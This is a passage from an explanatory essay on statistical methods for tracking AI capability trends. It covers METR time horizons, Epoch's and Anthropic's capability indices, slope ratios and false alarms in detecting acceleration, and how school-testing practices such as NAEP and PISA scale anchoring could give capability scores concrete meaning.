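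In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 re-analysis, horizons again changed much more than doubling times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people's times moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian also revised many individual horizons, but they don't dispute the exponential trend. They point out that neither METR's fit nor theirs uses release dates, so the growth over time isn't built into the method.

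The slope could be biased if stronger people worked on the harder tasks, because the recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. Suppose the people who did the short tasks would have needed twice the recorded time for the long ones. Measured by their time, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 24 hours, while GPT-4's would still be four minutes. The number of doublings between the two models would rise from 7.5 to 8.5, and the average doubling time over those three years would fall from 4.7 to 4.1 months.

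The shape of the curve is also uncertain, even when the average past slope is well known. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four different trend shapes fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well and predicted left-out data with similar accuracy, but their forecasts diverged strongly. For example, a trend with a steady doubling time of four months would increasingly diverge from one whose doubling time starts at four months and shrinks by 10% at each doubling.

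| Time from start | Steady doubling | Shrinking doubling time | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 doublings | 3.4 doublings | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 6 doublings | 8.7 doublings | 6.5 |
| 3 years | 9 doublings | 21.9 doublings | about 7,400 |

After a year, the two curves are much closer together than the ends of a typical METR interval.

### Anthropic's index and its slope ratio

Some developers now use such trends to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), first appeared in April 2026 in the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's safety policy counts it as a critical threshold when AI compresses two years of progress into one, so a doubling of the growth rate is especially relevant.

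The AECI applies Epoch's earlier public method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. The public and internal data are only sparsely linked, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. The fit also counts different settings of one model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as separate models, so there are fewer independent systems than entries.

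To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes the best setting of each of its models and keeps only models that set a new record. It then draws one line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. The unit of the scale cancels out, so slope ratios from the AECI and the public ECI can be compared even though the scores can't. The comparison still assumes that, within each scale, a one-point gap means the same difference in ability everywhere.

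Anthropic tried three breakpoints and reported ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. An unofficial online summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the slopes used to calculate two of these ratios.

| Breakpoint | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

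The slopes before the break are almost the same, so nearly all the difference between the last two ratios comes from the slopes after the break. With the break at Opus 4.6, that slope depends on only two models, released about two months apart. An error of 2 points in either direction in the gap between them would change the slope by 12 points a year, enough to put the ratio anywhere from 3.5 to 5.1. The lower ratios use more models and a longer period, so they deserve more weight.

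Mythos Preview's score is also less certain than those of older models, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These bars are probably too narrow as a measure of how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Any two of the refits share most of their data. For an estimate that behaves like a simple average, the spread of such refits is

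√((1 − f) / f)

times the error from choosing a whole new set of benchmarks of the same size, where f is the share kept. At 80% this factor is 0.5, so the bars should be about twice as wide. At 50% it would be 1.

Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the slope ratio relatively stable. For each earlier release, it refitted the index with only the data available at the time. This check matters because a new model could look like a break in the trend when it first appears, then fit the trend once more results come in. Anthropic still considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

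Anthropic accepted that its trend had steepened but concluded that AI assistance hadn't doubled the pace of progress. Researchers told the company that the main advances behind Mythos Preview came from people, with little help from the models of the time. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, partly because computing power also limits research. The interview evidence is largely confidential, so outsiders can check the slope of the trend more easily than Anthropic's explanation for it.

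### Later models and the public index

Anthropic later put Claude Opus 4.7 about 1.0 AECI points above a straight line fitted to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the same line. At that line's slope of 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the old trend and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. The slope for the same stretch had been 15.7 in the April analysis, so the estimate of the old trend was itself 13% lower in the later calculation.

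Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and didn't count toward the slope ratio. Leaving out such models makes sense for measuring the frontier, but it favours models whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose the scores of two equally capable models each have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. With four such models, the highest score will be about 2.1 points too high on average. A developer that starts releasing models more often could therefore seem to improve slightly faster than it does.

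Anthropic has continued to track the AECI, including in its system card for Claude Opus 5. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The assessment drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

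The public ECI offers some evidence that the bend isn't an artefact of private benchmarks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer comments on METR's assessment and notes that Anthropic's growth rate on the public index also roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. The writer suggests that both companies may have had the same one-time speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming later.

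In an invented example, OpenAI's rate doubles from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic's doubles from 9 to 18 in late 2025. Once Anthropic takes the lead, the growth rate of the best model in the industry rises only from 16 to 18. So a doubling at one company doesn't mean that the frontier's speed has doubled again. The public data for one company are sparse, and the timing of a speed-up alone can't rule out that coding agents contributed to it.

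Pretraining loss could provide evidence that doesn't depend on a selection of benchmarks. It measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to reason or follow instructions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's. Pachocki proposed using loss, along with other measures, to set common limits on how fast developers advance. But pretraining loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. If those gains caused the breaks in the ECI, the loss curve could stay smooth while the models became much more useful.

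### How often a steady trend looks like an acceleration

Ho and colleagues found that the trend accelerated 1.95-fold in April 2024, just below their threshold of 2. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the acceleration fell to about 1.7-fold and its date moved to mid-2024. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar acceleration in time horizons, whose doubling time fell from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75, but the two scales are not independent.

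In simulations with steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so a single alarm is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method would detect a true doubling 90% of the time. After an alarm, that probability rises to only 44%. It would rise to 68% with the lowest false-alarm rate Ho and colleagues found (14%), and to 36% with the highest (54%).

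Measuring over short periods is one reason for the false alarms. In one of Ho and colleagues' example settings, random variation in capability had a standard deviation of 0.05 units. If two models come out three months apart and each has an independent error of that size, the slope between them has a standard error of 0.28 units a year. If the true rate is 0.55, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from zero to 1.1. If the models come out a year apart, the standard error falls to 0.07.

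The computer also chooses the breakpoint that best fits the data. Even when progress is steady, random errors make some stretches look faster than others, and a search over all possible dates tends to find one of them. Anthropic reduces this problem by using three fixed breakpoints, but reporting only the largest of the three ratios would bring it back.

The 38% false-alarm rate comes from Ho and colleagues' simulations. The rate for Anthropic's index, the AECI, could be higher or lower, because the index has different benchmarks and fewer points on its trend line. Simulating steady progress with the AECI's release dates, gaps and error sizes would give its rate. Ho and colleagues suggest treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, and they expect that better methods from time-series statistics could reduce the number of false alarms.

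### What a report of a trend should state

Much of the information a reader needs is already in the Rosetta Stone work, although it is spread across the main text and appendices.

| What to state | Rosetta Stone figures |
|---|---|
| Which models count | Models that set a record at release, from 2023 onward |
| Rate and its interval | 0.55 units a year, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Rate with other selections of benchmarks | 0.43 to 0.64 |
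| Rate with an earlier starting date | 0.42 |
| Size and date of any break | 1.95-fold in April 2024, or about 1.7-fold in mid-2024 with early data |
| How often the method reports a break when there is none | 38% on average, from 14% to 54% |

A report should name the version of the index and state whether the breakpoint was fixed in advance. If the series crosses from one test suite to another, the report should include a linking error for that step, as PISA does for each pair of rounds. An interval for the trend should combine the linking error with the scatter of the models and the effect of choosing other tests.

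Finally, the developer or research group should publish the scores in a table, along with the results of each refit or draw, so that others can calculate the error of a difference between two scores or of a trend's slope. Anthropic published its AECI scores only as a chart, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out.

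## Giving a capability score concrete meaning

Even with a sound error bar, an ECI of 174 gives a reader no idea what a model can do. School tests have the same problem. In the 2025 round of PISA, pupils in OECD countries averaged 482 points in science, and few parents could say what a pupil with that score knows. Testing agencies deal with this through scale anchoring, which describes points on a scale by what test takers at those points can do. They usually start from an item map, a chart that places individual questions along the scale.

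### How NAEP and PISA describe their scales

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is the US government's regular survey of what pupils know. Moses outlines how programmes like it get from answers to descriptions:

1. Analysts estimate how the chance of answering each question correctly rises with a pupil's scale score.
2. They choose a response probability, such as 65%, and place each question at the score where pupils reach that success rate. NAEP uses 65% for questions that pupils answer in their own words and 74% for multiple-choice questions.
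3. They pick several points along the scale and gather the questions near each one.
4. Subject experts study each group of questions and write a general statement of the skills it requires. They assume that pupils at that point also have the skills described lower down.

NAEP's two percentages represent almost the same standard, because a pupil who knows the answer 65% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options will be right 74% of the time.

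The OECD, like the ECI, defines difficulty using a 50% chance of success. But when describing what pupils can do, it often reports a PISA question's difficulty at 62% instead. The item map in the OECD's *PISA 2006 Technical Report* (2009) places a science question about acid rain at 717 points and describes it as requiring pupils to recognise why an investigation needs a control.

PISA also divides its science scale into levels about 75 points wide. *Proficiency Levels*, from the US education statistics agency NCES, explains that every pupil in a level should be able to answer at least half of that level's questions. Success rates within a level still vary a lot.

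| Pupil's position in the level | Easiest questions | All questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 62% | 52% | 42% |
| Top | 78% | 70% | 62% |

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* describes Level 2 in science (410 to 484 points) as the baseline for taking part in society. Pupils at this level can give a simple scientific explanation of an everyday phenomenon, interpret simple data, and judge a source by a basic criterion such as expertise. A pupil who scores 410 gets the same description as the average pupil, who scores 482. But if the 2018 rates in the table still hold, the pupil at 410 will get the hardest Level 2 questions wrong more than half the time.

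Readers tend to assume, wrongly, that everyone at the level can do what such a description says and that nobody below it can. *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping* (Kolstad, 2018) gives an example of the second mistake, from a US survey of adult literacy. In 1993 the New York Times printed sample tasks from the survey and reported that about half of adults could not answer anything harder. One task, about repairing an appliance, was answered correctly by 72% of adults, but only 52% had reached the score that the survey required for it. The survey had set that score at an 80% chance of success, so many people below it could still do the task.

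Other critics doubt the descriptions themselves. Moses cites complaints that the experts' work is subjective and confusing, that statistical analysis may not support the resulting statements, and that some of the questions barely separate strong pupils from weak ones.

### Why the response probability matters

NAEP's response probability has changed for practical reasons. Its first scale of this kind, for the 1983–84 reading test, used 80%, which an influential paper had called the "mastery threshold". For mathematics in 1986, 80% left too few questions at the top level, so the staff chose 65%, midway between 80% and 50%. NAEP's governing board later found too few examples for its Advanced level at 65% and lowered the probability to 50%.

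The usual argument for a high threshold is that someone who succeeds only half the time has not mastered a task. Another argument is statistical: a correct answer to an open question gives the most information about pupils who have a two-thirds chance of success. Kolstad replies that wrong answers also give information, and that counting both makes the best threshold about 50%. He prefers 50% because a high threshold hides real ability. Nearly half of adults answered one of the literacy survey's questions correctly, but the 80% rule placed that question at 317, and only a quarter of adults scored above that. Someone who solved every task in the survey's two lowest levels and nine of the eleven in Level 3 would still have scored too low for Level 3.

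For AI benchmarks, the position at any response probability p follows from the formula behind the ECI:

position = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. In the table, 33% and 67% stand for exactly one third and two thirds.

| Response probability | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
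| 33% | 142.1 | 136.7 |
| 50% | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| 67% | 148.7 | 154.1 |
| 80% | 152.0 | 162.7 |

WeirdML and ARC-AGI look equally hard under the 50% rule. Under the 80% rule WeirdML looks harder by more than 10 points, and under a 33% rule it looks easier. GPT-5, with a score of 150, has "reached" both benchmarks under the 50% rule, only ARC-AGI under the 67% rule, and neither under the 80% rule. Kolstad shows the same effect with two invented school questions, which are 30 points apart at 50% and 53 points apart at 65%.

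Choosing between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons is the same decision, but it changes the test taker's score instead of the task's place on the scale. Kolstad notes that moving every question up a scale is mathematically equivalent to subtracting points from everyone's score. In one part of the literacy survey, raising the required success rate from 50% to 65% was like subtracting 17 to 20 points from every adult, on a scale with levels 50 points wide. He knew of no testing system that openly lowered scores this way, probably because the public would not accept it. Moving from a 50% to an 80% horizon does so openly, because the task lengths stay the same and the model's time horizon gets shorter.

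If all models had the same slope, their 50% and 80% horizons would also show the same trend. On METR's common-slope curve, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 5.3 times its 80% horizon. Every other model would have the same ratio, so the 80% chart would be the 50% chart moved down by 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' 80% horizon would trail their 50% horizon by almost nine months.

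Kolstad suggests that the right value may depend on which mistake is worse. For a literacy course meant for people who really need it, he would set the value below 50%. The same argument applies to AI. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs to know which tasks it almost always completes, but someone worried about misuse needs to know which tasks it completes occasionally, because an attacker can try again. In the earlier example of a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.79, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the 20% horizon is more than 11 hours.

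### Benchmarks as landmarks

For each benchmark, Epoch AI plots a curve of the expected score at every ECI value, drawn over the real results. A reader can look up what an ECI of 140 means for a familiar test, but individual models can be far from the curve. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, eight models with almost the same ECI had very different scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a US school mathematics competition.

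| AI model | ECI | Score on OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025 preview) | 138.6 | 73% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 138.6 | 64% |
| Grok 3 | 138.1 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 138.0 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 138.3 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 138.4 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 | 36% |

The average is 51%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The four lowest scores all belong to versions of Claude, so a reader who knew the developer as well as the ECI could have guessed more accurately. An index for a single field helps with this. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, its mathematics results are what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

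The scatter is somewhat larger than the typical error of about 10 points that Ho and colleagues found when they predicted held-back scores. Their test is the best evidence that benchmark curves can predict scores, but it covers only benchmarks whose curves they could already estimate from other models. A new task has no estimated difficulty or slope to put into the formula.

Anthropic does something similar in its chart of AECI scores, which includes bars for a handful of benchmarks. Each bar runs from the AECI that implies a 25% score on that benchmark to the AECI that implies 75%, with 50% in between. A bar's length also shows how steeply benchmark scores rise with capability, which a single mark would not. On Epoch's scale, ARC-AGI's bar would run from 140 to 151 and WeirdML's from 132 to 159. Anthropic's bars don't help interpret public ECI scores, and they are least informative about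 the strongest models because most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy for those models.

A more basic weakness of both aids is that a benchmark is a poorer landmark than a single question. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of questions at difficulties of 130, 145 and 160, all with a slope of 0.2. A model at 145 has a 95% chance on each easy question, 50% on each middle one and 5% on each hard one. Its expected score is 50%, but it has a 50% chance on only a third of the questions. An item map would show the three groups separately, and experts could try to work out what makes the hard ones hard. A reader given only the benchmark's name could easily picture a typical question as one that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

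### Example tasks and written levels

Example tasks, such as METR's 56-minute task of writing a data-conversion script, come closer to a school item map. A reader can compare a new task with these examples, estimate how long an expert would need for it, and look up the predicted success rate.

Each of those steps adds error. About a fifth of METR's own estimates of task length were off by more than a factor of four, and an ordinary reader is unlikely to do better. For the model with a two-hour horizon, a fourfold error on a two-hour task moves the predicted success rate from 50% to 25% or 75%. Even with a perfect estimate of length, the outcome would be uncertain, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty for AI.

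Tests by METR and by Nguyen and Fithian on left-out task families show that the time a task takes humans has some predictive value. They don't show whether someone who sees a few example tasks can predict the result on a task from their own work, which may be messier than anything in the suite.

Every level on ADeLe's scales has a written description. On the scale for spatial and physical reasoning, level 3 includes predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind, and level 5 includes writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device. On most of the knowledge scales, the levels run from primary school at 1 to graduate study at 5. Anyone can rate a new question on these scales before any model has answered it, which isn't possible with a benchmark curve.

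ADeLe also has the most relevant test of prediction, which used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. The predictions were at least as good as those of other methods, and clearly better on questions unlike the ones used for fitting. So far the test covers only text questions answered without tools. A reader who knows only one of a model's 18 scores will also predict less well than a method that uses all the ratings.

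Readers can also misread the levels, as they often misread school test scores. A score of 5 on a knowledge scale means that a model should succeed about half the time on questions rated 5 on that scale and no higher than 5 on any other, not that it can answer graduate-level questions reliably.

### People and earlier models as landmarks

The four-axis version of Epoch's index shows where its nine human groups fall on each axis. A label such as "domain expert" is easy to remember, but it suggests that a model at that position can do what the expert does. The best models score above all nine groups on the axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning, although the tests that define this axis mostly reward wide factual recall. On a test of hazardous chemistry, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but few people would conclude that the model is a better working chemist.

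The four-axis index predicted held-out scores better than a version without its assumptions about human and model rankings. This result supports the statistical model more than it supports the labels. No comparable test shows that a model placed level with an expert will succeed on a new task that the expert can do.

People could be better landmarks if they answered the same questions as the models. Researchers did something close to this for ADeLe with 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test that eighth-graders take. They rated the questions on ADeLe's scales and used pupils' published success rates to place the median pupil and a pupil at the top fifth. AI models overtook the stronger pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of scales that allowed a comparison. The method works because readers know roughly who an eighth-grader is, and because the questions were rated on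 ADeLe's scales, so the models didn't have to take TIMSS.

A more informal landmark is the distance between two well-known models. In Epoch AI's earlier data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.7 and GPT-5 scored 150, so a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" was about 24 points. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is one such jump above GPT-5, although the two models' scores come from different versions of the index. The jump would have been about 28 points if measured from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 122.2.

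The comparison gives people who have used both models a sense of the distance between them, but it is little help in predicting performance on particular tasks. A jump of 24.3 points raises the expected score from 5% to 90% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only from 5% to 27% on one as shallow as WeirdML. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%, so another jump of the same size can add at most 13 percentage points.

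### What an item map for AI would need

An item map for AI would first need results on individual questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard has them, though only for quiz-style questions, and METR has them for its software tasks. The map's makers would estimate each question's difficulty and slope, then leave out questions that barely separate strong models from weak ones. NAEP used a similar rule for its first scale, and about half of the reading questions met it. The map should give each question's position at two response probabilities, such as 50% and 80%, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

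Experts would then look for what the questions near each point have in common. This may be harder with AI than with pupils, because a shape puzzle that most adults find easy can be about as hard for AI models as a graduate physics question. The mapmakers could test the descriptions by holding back a third of the questions and asking a second group of experts to place them using only the descriptions. If those placements hardly agree with the fitted positions, the descriptions aren't good enough to publish. Separate maps for mathematics, software and other fields would probably work better than one general map, just as PISA has a separate scale for each subject.

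Whoever defines the levels would also have to choose their width. For a pupil at the bottom of a PISA level, the log-odds of success are about 0.8 lower on the level's hardest questions than on its easiest. If the log-odds of success on each question rose with ECI as steeply as ARC-AGI's curve, a level built to the same standard would span only 4 ECI points. The best models have recently gained about 19 points a year, so they would pass a level every two to three months. Models would take longer to pass wider levels, but the level descriptions would be less accurate for models at the bottom of each level.

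Readers also need to see real tasks. On NAEP's 2011 mathematics map, some descriptions link to the full question, the scoring guide and pupils' answers, while the rest describe questions that NAEP was still using. AI testers have even more reason to separate released tasks from those still in use, because developers may train on anything public. Once testers release a task, they should stop counting it toward scores, and they need new tasks to replace it.

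The mapmakers could use fresh questions to test whether the map predicts anything. They would place the questions on the map using the descriptions or older models' results, and only then run a new model on them. If the model's predicted chance of success is two thirds on each of 300 questions, it should get about 200 right, and if the questions are independent, chance would usually keep its score between 184 and 216. A score of 150 would mean that the map was wrong for that model or that kind of question. Publishing these checks for each developer's models would also reveal patterns like Claude's low scores on OTIS Mock AIME.

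Finally, the map should mark where its descriptions end. In 2006, PISA did not describe what pupils below Level 1 in science could do, because it had too few questions that easy. ADeLe has the same gap at the top of its scale, where some models score above 5 but no question has a level above 5. A description of level 6 would be a guess until testers had written questions at that level and seen some models pass them and others fail.
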